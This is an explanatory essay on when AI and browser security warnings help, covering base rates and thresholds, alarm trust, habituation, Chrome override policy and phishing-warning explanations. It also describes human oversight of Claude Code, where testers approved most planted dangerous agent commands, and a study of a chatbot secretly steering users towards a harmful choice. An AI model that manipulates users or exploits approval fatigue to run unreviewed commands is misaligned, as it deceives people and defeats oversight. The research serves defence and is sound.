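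A higher base rate also makes a "safe" verdict less reliable. When half of the messages are scams, one "safe" verdict in 21 is wrong. A chatbot can reduce the uncertainty by asking for facts that the message doesn't contain, such as whether the person is expecting a parcel.

### The cost of each error

Whether to give a warning that is 7% likely to be correct depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *p* is the probability that an item is dangerous, given everything the advisor knows about it. *C*_false is the harm from warning about a safe item, and *C*_miss is the harm from letting a dangerous one through. For now, we assume that users obey warnings and that correct verdicts do no harm.

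Expected cost of warning = (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

Expected cost of staying silent = *p* × *C*_miss

Warning is the cheaper choice when *p* × *C*_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

For a person looking for a recipe, a false alarm costs perhaps $1 in time, because another page will do just as well, while a dangerous page might lead to a $500 loss. The threshold for warning is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so a 7% chance of danger easily justifies a warning. Across the 100,000 sites in the example, the false alarms would cost $1,199 and the correct warnings would prevent losses of $47,500.

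A small shop might use an advisor to screen orders. A false alarm makes the owner reject a real customer and lose $100, and a fraudulent order costs $400. The threshold for warning is therefore 100/500, or 20%. With the same base rate and error rates, false alarms would cost the shop $119,900, while correct warnings would prevent only $38,000 in losses. The shop would be better off without the advisor, unless the advisor could warn only when the evidence was stronger.

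Many detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which it triggers a warning. A lower cut-off catches more threats and raises more false alarms. The right cut-off depends on the base rate as well as the costs. If *b* is the base rate, the evidence should be at least this many times more common among dangerous items than among harmless ones:

(*C*_false / *C*_miss) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

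For the shop, the required multiplier is about 250 when one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, but the advisor's warnings have a multiplier of only 79. If the owner submits only doubtful orders, of which one in ten is fraudulent, the required multiplier falls to 2.25. A developer who uses the same cut-off for automatic scanning and users' questions will therefore warn too often in one setting or too rarely in the other.

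If users ignore some warnings but obey correct warnings and false alarms equally often, the benefit and the loss from warning shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises if a false alarm makes people less likely to obey the next warning or leads them to switch the advisor off, because *C*_false then includes the resulting losses. Google had a similar concern about Chrome's malware warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) explains that Chrome lets users click past the warning partly because a user determined to reach a blocked site might otherwise disable Safe Browsing and lose its protection in future.

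### Who bears the cost

The harms of false alarms and missed warnings often fall on different people, and the developer who sets the threshold may bear little of either. A false alarm can waste the user's time or make them miss a delivery, and the sender or website owner can lose a customer. On February 4, 2013, Google's malware list included an advertising network whose homepage attackers had compromised. Chrome then showed warnings on sites that carried the network's advertisements, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Among users who shared statistics with Google, the number of malware warnings rose from about 100,000 on a typical day to 1,254,520. The advertising company called the warnings a false alarm. The newspapers stood to lose readers because of a threshold they had no say in.

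A missed threat harms the person who loses money or a password, and sometimes a bank that refunds the loss or a contact whom the attacker targets from the stolen account. Developers hear about both missed threats and false alarms, but not in proportion to the harm each causes. Stolen savings make news, whereas someone who deletes a real message after a false alarm may never learn that it was real. A developer who mainly fears blame for missed threats will therefore set the threshold too low, and one who mainly fears annoying users will set it too high. Protecting an advisor from manipulation can also add false alarms.

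### Obeying alarms and relying on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means taking no precautions while the system is silent. For example, a pilot with a carburettor ice warning light complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the system by not checking for ice while the light is off.

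In theory, compliance and reliance should be independent. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. False alarms would then make people slower to obey alarms, and misses would make them check more during silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two faulty alarms. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of the 80 trials, but one gave false alarms and the other missed failures.

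| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |

The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. Students with the miss-prone alarm behaved much as the theory predicts. They responded to every correct alarm, and when the alarm was silent, they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures it missed.

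Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They kept checking it anyway, and even while the alarm was silent, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone alarm or no alarm. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, and error rates this high would be unusual in a commercial product.

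Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with more accurate advice. They showed 60 students blurred images of nine digits and asked whether each image contained a 3, which counted as a threat. Before each image, a red or green cue showed the system's verdict. They varied how often one colour was correct (75% or 95%) and kept the other correct 90% of the time.

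The accuracy of red cues affected how far students followed green ones, but not vice versa. When red cues were right 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though green cues were right 90% of the time. They did rely on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time. Doubts about the system led all the groups to give fewer correct answers than they would have by simply following the cues.

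The cause of the asymmetry is uncertain. One proposal is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, but Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every image whether their answer was correct, so both errors were easy to see. Another is that people fear overlooking a threat more than raising a false alarm, and go back to checking for themselves after any failure. A third is that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own, but Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, found no such preference in a simulated baggage-screening task.

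The asymmetry also has exceptions, so false alarms may not always be the more damaging error. In some experiments, misses have also reduced compliance slightly. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses lowered reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in alarm accuracy.

These results suggest that an AI advisor's false alarms can make both its warnings and its "safe" verdicts less useful. If WhatsApp wrongly warns someone about a new client, they may start checking every unknown sender, including those it doesn't flag. These checks will sometimes catch a scam that the advisor missed, but they also take up time that the advisor should have saved. The effect may be weaker or slower to appear outside the laboratory, because users often don't learn that a warning was false, and a missed threat may do its harm long before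 anyone discovers it.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

The threshold formula applies to users as well as the developer. Users who see a warning should turn back if the probability of danger exceeds the threshold set by their own potential losses. With the advisor whose warnings are correct 7% of the time, clicking through is the better choice if the user would lose less than about 13 times as much from an attack as from turning back. That might be true of someone opening a hobby forum with a password they use nowhere else, but not of someone logging in to a bank.

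Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that users can be rational to reject security advice, because the effort of following it may outweigh the harm it prevents. On this view, when people follow a warning that is usually wrong, many give something up so that a few can avoid a loss, which gives each person some reason to reject it.

Users may have had good reason to ignore some certificate warnings. Felt's *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings* lists several harmless causes. Developers sign certificates for their own test sites, and companies issue certificates that browsers don't recognise. A hotel Wi-Fi login page can interrupt a secure connection, or a certificate may cover one part of a site's address but not another. A developer who clicks past a warning about their own test server has information the browser lacks, and for that user the probability of an attack is close to zero.

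Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings far more often than malware warnings, as one would expect if people discount warnings that are often false. But the two warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, which may also explain the difference. Felt's planned improvements included recognising certificates the browser had seen before and detecting Wi-Fi login pages, which would reduce false alarms without requiring more effort from users.

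A high clickthrough rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that users are making mistakes. To judge that, a researcher also needs to know how often the warnings are correct and what users lose by obeying them. Ignoring warnings can be sensible, but that doesn't mean any particular user has weighed the risk. The many Chrome users who clicked past a certificate warning almost immediately can't have thought much about that site, although they may have been applying a rule learned from earlier false alarms. The user's calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as colleagues on the same network.

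People can also take useless warnings too seriously. In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students used a warning indicator while looking for a visual signal. They partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but those with an uninformative one kept responding to it throughout. The indicator was especially hard to ignore when it was integrated with the information they were judging. False alarms from an AI advisor might similarly be harder to dismiss if it highlights suspicious phrases inside a message.

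### Familiar sites and malware warnings

Clicking through is much harder to defend for malware warnings, because so few of them were false alarms. To find out why people ignored these warnings anyway, Almuhimedi and colleagues changed Chrome to record whether a user had visited the blocked site before, then analysed 3,875,758 warnings from four weeks in early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about sites that were not.

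The researchers also ran an online survey to find out what people were thinking, and received 1,386 usable responses. They showed participants a Chrome malware warning for YouTube and one for an obscure personal blog, and asked what they would do. In the standard version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. Across all versions, 34% thought an infected computer was the most likely result of continuing to YouTube, compared with 77% for the blog. Many cited YouTube's reputation or their own trouble-free visits, and participants said the warning was probably a mistake. These answers describe imagined behaviour, but the browser data are consistent with them.

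The participants' reasoning is partly sound. If a familiar site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, a warning that multiplies the odds by 79 still leaves the chance below 0.1%, so users would be right to disbelieve it. The participants were wrong to apply this reasoning to a warning with far fewer false alarms. They also seemed unaware that attackers can briefly take over a reputable site, which makes past safe visits weak evidence that the site is safe now.

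Some participants confused the malware warning with certificate warnings. One trusted YouTube because "sometimes the internet browser doesn't have the right certificate." False alarms from one type of warning can apparently make people doubt a more accurate type that looks similar.

Familiarity with a site doesn't fully explain the variation in clickthrough rates. The daily rate for previously visited sites ranged from 15.6% to 54.3%, and the share of warnings that concerned such sites didn't account for the swings in the overall rate. News coverage may have played a part. On February 4, 2013, when the advertising company and news outlets described the warnings as false alarms, users clicked through 15% of them. Five days later, a similar incident affected other popular sites, but news reports and social media posts urged people to obey the warnings, and users clicked through 8%. Almuhimedi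 and colleagues treat the comparison as anecdotal, since the incidents may have differed in other ways.

The researchers recommended a special warning for trusted sites, to tell users that the site is usually safe but that someone has temporarily compromised it. A chatbot could similarly confirm that the courier named in a fake message is a real company and explain why the message probably didn't come from it. The user could then accept the warning without having to think badly of the courier.

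### Accuracy and users' trust

Controlled experiments with phishing tools confirm that people respond to how accurate an advisor is. In *A comparison of features in a crowdsourced phishing warning system*, Nguyen, Jensen and colleagues (2021) asked 438 students to judge emails with help from simulated warnings based on other people's reports. The researchers varied the number of reports, who had made them, how accurate the warnings were, and whether students saw the accuracy rate.

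Accuracy had the largest effect. According to the summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), students given more accurate warnings caught more phishing emails, wrongly rejected fewer real ones, followed the warnings more often and felt less anxious. Nguyen and colleagues varied accuracy separately from its disclosure, so this result is evidence for making warnings more accurate, but it doesn't show that publishing an accuracy figure would have the same effects.

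Chen, Zahedi and Abbasi (2021), in *Trust calibration of automated security IT artifacts*, studied tools that detect phishing websites. As Hydari and colleagues describe the experiment, 865 participants each judged ten websites with help from a detector. Some sites imitated real banks or pharmacies, and others belonged to invented businesses. A more accurate detector led to better-calibrated trust, which predicted greater reliance on the detector and more success in avoiding phishing sites. The detector's speed made no significant difference.

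Chen and colleagues found that people were worse at matching their trust to the detector's reliability when the consequences were more severe. This is a problem for the threshold formula, which recommends warning on weaker evidence when a missed threat would be very harmful, and so produces more false alarms in those same settings.

People don't rely fully on a tool just because it is accurate. Walton College's *Phishing for Billions When Accuracy Isn’t Enough* describes research by Steelman, Schuetz and Syler in which 97% of users relied only partly on a tool that the researchers had described as 100% accurate. Users also wanted to know how the tool worked and what it did with their information. Frequent warnings increased trust when the tool was accurate and reduced it when many warnings were wrong. However, people can stop paying attention to even accurate warnings when they are repeated.

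A developer who does publish an accuracy figure has to choose one that fits the user's situation. For the advisor in the opening example, the developer could truthfully report that 7% of warnings are correct when it scans every website, or that 90% are correct when one item in ten is dangerous. A user who read only the first figure might dismiss a warning about a message they had good reason to doubt, while a user who read only the second might abandon a dozen harmless websites for every dangerous one they avoided.

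## How repeated warnings lose attention

Someone can believe a warning is accurate and still stop noticing it. This is habituation, in which a person's response to something weakens as they meet it repeatedly. It differs from the distrust that false alarms cause, which depends on how earlier warnings turned out. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe habituation as a simpler kind of learning that requires no link between the warning and a consequence. It happens without conscious awareness, and biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones.

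The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of a warning when it first appears and automatically compares later warnings with that model. When they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely, but attention returns when they differ. Attention should therefore fall with repetition and partly recover after a break, as the memory fades. It should also fall for other things that look like the original warning.

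Habituation and distrust call for different remedies. Making an advisor more accurate should increase trust in it, but people can habituate even to warnings that are always right. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the warnings people see most often tend to be false alarms. Vance and colleagues cite a 2012 laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have meant that they no longer noticed warnings, or that they had learned to disbelieve them.

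### Brain activity and eye movements

Researchers have measured habituation directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then fell further with each repetition.

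This effect applies to warnings too. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, six times each. Brain activity kept falling over the six repetitions, by about as much for the warnings as for the screenshots, but it rose in two regions associated with mind wandering. General tiredness can't explain the decline, because screenshots that appeared only once drew a stronger response than the final repetitions in nearly every region.

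As a remedy, the researchers proposed polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports brain scans of 25 people, in which attention-related regions habituated less to polymorphic warnings than to conventional ones. Of the 12 variations the researchers designed, four held attention best: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion and a zoom.

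The researchers then tested those four with 80 people, who used their own computers. According to the Fox School of Business (2017), participants installed Chrome extensions that asked for permissions ranging from mild to deeply concerning. The researchers used mouse movements as a stand-in for attention, and again found less habituation when the permission window changed its appearance. Neither experiment tested whether the extra attention led people to make safer choices.

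A longer experiment by Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over a working week. At the same time each day, participants lay in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 four times in a different form each time. People scan a familiar picture less thoroughly than a new one, even if they don't consciously recognise it. Participants' eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

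People's attention to the warnings recovered only slightly overnight. Their eyes paused on a warning an average of 0.37 more times at the first view each day than at the last view the day before. In the eye-tracking data, this recovery appeared to shrink over the week. The researchers estimated from statistical models that changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week. Changing the appearance didn't increase the overnight recovery.

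### Three weeks of app permissions

Less attention doesn't always lead to worse decisions. A person who recognises a warning at a glance and always heeds it is as safe as one who reads it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether repetition changed behaviour.

Researchers built an app store for Android phones and told students that someone else ran it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students picked three apps out of ten, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these rules and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

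The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed each time for another 47. The changing warning used 16 designs, half of them animated, and the researchers introduced a new set of four every four days to keep it novel. Students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, and about a third of these listed a forbidden permission.

Students whose warning always looked the same and students whose warning changed in appearance both began by rejecting 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the first group rejected 55% and the second 76%. In the researchers' model, each additional warning reduced the odds of obeying, but by less than half as much when the appearance changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would obey the next risky warning, although that estimate is imprecise.

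Part of the decline could be distrust of the warnings, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues point out that installing the apps had no bad consequences in either group, yet adherence stayed much higher in one of them. Distrust could still have widened the gap, because students who installed more forbidden apps had more chances to learn that the apps did no harm.

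The analysis included only warnings with a forbidden permission, so it doesn't show whether a changing appearance also made students reject more of the harmless apps, which would be a drawback in a real app store. Three weeks may also be too short to tell whether people eventually get used to the changes themselves.

### Habituation to similar-looking notices

Routine notices can make users less attentive to a security warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, a box styled like a Firefox permission request reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to move on. For some participants, a different message, apparently triggered by the picture's source website, replaced the score box after the first picture. Others saw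 it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

The table gives the share who accepted the risky option, converted from the odds in the study's statistical model.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | After 1 picture | After 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
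| Save a program | Slight | 3% | 3% |

The rise is statistically significant for location sharing and borderline for add-ons, and the other two messages show no significant change. As a check for tiredness, some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They responded about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one, so they had not simply become tired.

Visual similarity is a less certain explanation for the differences between the messages, because their content differed too. Almost nobody accepted the request to save a program, which probably seemed out of place in a picture-sorting task whatever it looked like. Participants may also have become absorbed in the task and dismissed anything that interrupted it.

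If the effect holds outside the laboratory, users can habituate to an AI advisor's warnings before they see one. The paper cites an analysis of about 40,000 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. A warning that looks like those notifications would get less attention even the first time it appeared. Software makers encourage a consistent look because it makes programs easier to use, so a security warning that stands out has to break the usual design rules.

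### How long to remember an override

Designers can also reduce repetition by showing fewer warnings. When someone overrides a browser's certificate warning, the browser can save that decision and stop showing the warning on later visits. If it saves the decision only briefly, a person who regularly uses a site with an expired certificate keeps seeing the same false alarm. But if the decision is saved for a long time, someone who clicked past a warning about a real attack stays exposed without being warned again.

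Chrome used to remember a user's decision to override a warning only until the browser closed, mainly because this was easy to program. An average session lasted slightly less than a day. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) randomly assigned Chrome users to this policy or one of five that remembered overrides for longer. The experiment ran for three months so that even the longest overrides could begin to expire, and the researchers then collected data on 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days.

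The study measured adherence and a "regret rate." Regret meant that someone who had overridden a warning turned back when it reappeared after the override expired.

| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
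| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The 19-point rise in adherence is almost as large as the effect of Chrome's redesigned warning. But some of the rise occurs simply because remembered overrides remove repeat warnings from the count, as in the earlier comparison of Chrome with Firefox. Adherence alone can't show whether people also took the remaining warnings more seriously over time, as Weinberger and Felt hoped they would.

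The regret rate is also approximate, because someone who gets distracted and closes the page counts as having changed their mind. Even so, the rate was higher when overrides were remembered for longer, which suggests that longer periods have a real drawback. When Chrome remembered overrides for three months, about a quarter of those who saw the warning again turned back. Some of them might have done so much sooner under a shorter policy.

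Weinberger and Felt decided to accept a rise of up to five points in the regret rate, which made one week the best choice. They said that another company might weigh the two measures differently. Chrome adopted the policy in September 2015, and over the next 9.3 million warnings, adherence was 72% and the regret rate was 18%.

Chrome also deletes a user's override of a certificate warning as soon as the site presents a valid certificate. If a traveller clicks past a warning during an attack on a hotel network, Chrome will therefore warn them about later attacks once they have visited the site over a safe connection. This limits the harm from a mistake without repeating a false alarm for people who use a permanently misconfigured site.

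Users didn't have a clear view of how long Chrome should remember a decision. In surveys after the change, about half of respondents said they didn't know the current policy. 58% of Australian respondents and 51% of American respondents wanted Chrome to remember a decision only while they were using the site, which would bring back many of the repeated warnings.

Coding agents similarly let users avoid repeated prompts, but the permission can be far broader. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Few of these rules were narrow, since about 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission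 prompts.

When a user overrides a certificate error in Chrome, the browser remembers the choice for a week, and only for that error on that site. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program is much broader, because it covers future commands the user has never seen, including harmful ones. The rule stops the repeated prompts, but the user loses the chance to review most of what the agent does.

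### Approving an AI agent's commands

Users who keep the prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its August 2026 figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes.

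This contrast fits habituation but doesn't prove it, because users could review plans and commands with equal care and still reject many more plans. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a task, which gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does. Plans also probably appear less often, and a user may reject one just to ask for a small change.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment, where approving the planted command did no damage. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check.

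| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

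The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but the study can't rule out other causes. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Some may have been tired, and the study had no equivalent of the yellow duck to test for fatigue. They had also seen dozens of harmless commands, which gave them some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

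Even if habituation within the session caused the whole decline, it would account for few of the wrong approvals. At the early refusal rate of 17%, the testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The other 874 or so wrong approvals must have had another cause. Some testers may already have been habituated from approving similar prompts in their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason for it.

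The test environment probably also made people less careful. Testers had none of their own files or projects at risk, and browser studies have found that people take more risks when they aren't using their own accounts. Programmers working on their own code might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and may have been unrelated to the task. A harmful command that looks like a sensible next step would be harder to spot.

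Anthropic commissioned the study and used the results to support a change to its product. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but an independent replication would be more convincing. It should also include harmless commands, because the 89% figure doesn't show how often the check blocks commands that users want. The gap between the testers and the check is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

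### Whether varied wording helps

There is little evidence that a language model can prevent habituation by phrasing each warning differently. In the three-week app experiment, the warning that always kept the same design still had changing text, because it listed different permissions for different apps, yet adherence fell from 87% to 55%. Claude Code's prompts also contain new commands each time, and the testers refused fewer of the dangerous ones as sessions went on.

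People who have stopped reading a message can't respond to new wording. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The variations that slowed habituation in the brain-imaging work, such as colour and movement, were visible without reading.

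People who ask a chatbot about a message will probably keep reading its verdicts. They seem more likely to become habituated to cautions they didn't ask for, such as a closing sentence advising them to check with the company directly. If a chatbot adds much the same sentence to every answer, users may learn to skip the last paragraph, even when it contains a specific warning about their message. Small changes in phrasing wouldn't help much if the paragraph always has the same length, position and tone. This prediction comes from the work on similar-looking notices, and none of the habituation experiments described here used warnings written by a language model.

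Some designers of AI warnings already try to limit repetition. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that warns people when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. In early interviews, users thought repeated warnings could become a burden, so the final version interrupts the conversation only once, after the chatbot's third reply. Later manipulative replies get a small tag that names the type of pressure, and users can click it for an explanation. A button in the corner grows and wiggles when the system detects something new, much like two of the variations that held attention best in the brain scans.

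In one study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful choice. Those who saw warning tags shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's goal 78% less than those who didn't. But each conversation lasted only seven to ten user messages, so the result doesn't show whether people would still notice the tags after weeks of use.

If an AI advisor varied the appearance of its warnings, users would also lose a fixed label for serious threats. An advisor could instead keep the label constant and use it rarely. To compare the two approaches, researchers could randomly assign people to fixed or changing warnings for several months and include some false alarms. They could then see whether changing the appearance helps people notice real threats or just makes them obey more warnings, including false ones.

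## How explanations affect understanding, compliance and error

An AI advisor usually gives a reason with its verdict. For example, a chatbot that calls a delivery text a scam might add that the link leads to a site registered last week. That reason could teach the user how this kind of fraud works, persuade them to delete the message, or help them notice that the advisor is wrong.

An explanation can affect understanding, compliance or error without affecting the other two. Someone may understand that fake courier sites collect card numbers and still pay the fee because they are expecting a parcel. Someone else may obey a warning and learn little from it, as many Chrome users apparently did after the redesign. And if the text really came from the courier, a clear and convincing explanation of why it is a scam makes the person more likely to keep believing the false warning.

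Understanding, compliance and error detection need separate tests. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to judge new messages without help, and compliance by counting how often they click through warnings. To find out whether people detect the advisor's errors, researchers have to include some wrong verdicts and see whether people reject those more often than the correct ones.

### Explained phishing warnings

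The largest field test found little benefit from giving reasons. Lain and colleagues worked with a company that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Some employees saw no warning, some saw a short banner like Outlook's standard one with a warning that the email seemed suspicious, and some saw a detailed banner that also listed reasons, such as a sender's address that didn't match the displayed name. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling macros in an attachment.

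| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

The banners with and without a list of reasons both helped a great deal, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Lain and colleagues kept the look of the ordinary Outlook banner, so employees who recognised it may not have read the reasons. All the emails in this comparison were phishing, so it can't show whether reasons help people spot a false alarm.

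Explanations have looked more promising in dialogs that interrupt the user. In *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*, Desolda, Aneke and colleagues (2023) wrote messages about seven features of phishing websites that ordinary users could grasp. Each message described the feature, the hazard and the possible consequences of ignoring the warning. Users found most of the messages understandable, but the researchers claimed only "some potential" for keeping people away from malicious sites.

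*Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by Greco and colleagues in which adding an explanation to an email program's warning dialog cut the clickthrough rate on phishing links from 20.8% to 11.8%. The dialog interrupted people as they tried to follow a link, which may be why they read the explanation. The setting could also explain the difference, because these people were taking part in a study, whereas the employees who ignored the detailed banner were at work.

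Experts wrote those explanations by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated when attackers change tactics. *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) instead uses GPT-4o to classify emails and write warnings for those it identifies as phishing. In a study with 20 participants, people tended to find these explanations more understandable, interesting and trustworthy than the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The study measured opinions and did not test whether the explanations led to safer behavior.

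### Clearer explanations and safer behaviour

Cau and colleagues tested behaviour with 750 people. They told participants that the study was evaluating a new email program, and asked them to work through 14 emails as an office worker called Alice. Two of the emails were phishing, and clicking the link in either one brought up a warning. For 600 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B had written the explanation in the warning. (Both models are far behind the best ones now in use.) The other 150 came from the earlier experiment and had seen explanations written by experts.

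Some of the model-written explanations named a suspicious feature of the email. Others were counterfactual, meaning they described what would have to change for the email to count as safe. For example, the link's text would have to match its real destination.

Cau and colleagues found that people who saw Claude's feature-based explanations clicked past 7.5% or 8.9% of phishing warnings (the paper reports both figures), compared with about 14.6% for those who saw Llama's. No pair of versions differed significantly, and the gap between these two was only marginal. The researchers concluded that a model can replace the experts without making users less safe. That is plausible, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

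Participants rated Llama's explanations as easier to understand than the experts', yet Llama's feature-based version had the highest clickthrough rate. People who clicked through had often understood the warning but dismissed it as a false alarm, a problem that simpler wording wouldn't solve.

Cau and colleagues also included a false alarm by attaching a warning to a link in a genuine email. Few participants realized the warning was wrong.

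| Style of explanation (both models) | Clicked past warnings about phishing | Clicked past the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

With either style, people obeyed the false alarm about as often as the correct warnings, and the difference between the styles was not significant. Cau and colleagues present the 10.0% figure as an advantage of counterfactual explanations, but by their own criterion it is a drawback, because people who turned back gave up a safe link.

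The false alarm shows how an accurate reason can mislead. The explanation was that the link's text didn't match its destination. This was true, because the text was something like "click here", but it is also true of links in many genuine emails. A user who checked the reason would have found it accurate, and might not have known that it was weak evidence that the email was fake.

The researchers also considered Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro but excluded them because neither would produce an explanation for the false alarm. In a real advisor, the developer could make use of such failures by having the system recheck any warning the model can't explain before showing it.

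### Learning to recognise phishing

Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, found that explanations can teach people to recognise phishing on their own. Their system, PhishXplain, runs a small language model on the user's computer. When the browser blocks a site, the system marks up to four suspicious features on a screenshot and explains each one. The researchers showed 75 people these warnings for four phishing sites, and another 75 a generic warning for the same sites. Everyone then judged eight new sites without warnings.

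| Warnings seen beforehand | Phishing sites judged correctly | Harmless sites judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | 87% | 74% |
| Generic | 60% | 65% |

The improvement was significant on phishing sites and borderline on harmless ones. If the explanations had only made people more suspicious, people would have rejected more harmless sites. People who knew least about security gained the most, and those who knew a lot did about equally well with either kind of warning.

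The experiment's conditions favored learning. People had to explain why each site was phishing, and they could reread the warning before answering. They judged the new phishing sites in the same session, and those sites had features like the ones in the warnings.

Lain and colleagues found the opposite in a longer workplace study. When employees fell for a simulated phishing email, half were sent to a page that explained the cues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes. Among employees assigned to this training, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of the others. Nobody had to study the page, which may be one reason it didn't help. It may also have given employees a false sense of security, since 43% of the survey respondents who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe.

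### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Research on general AI advice has looked more closely at how people respond to errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a prepared response from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

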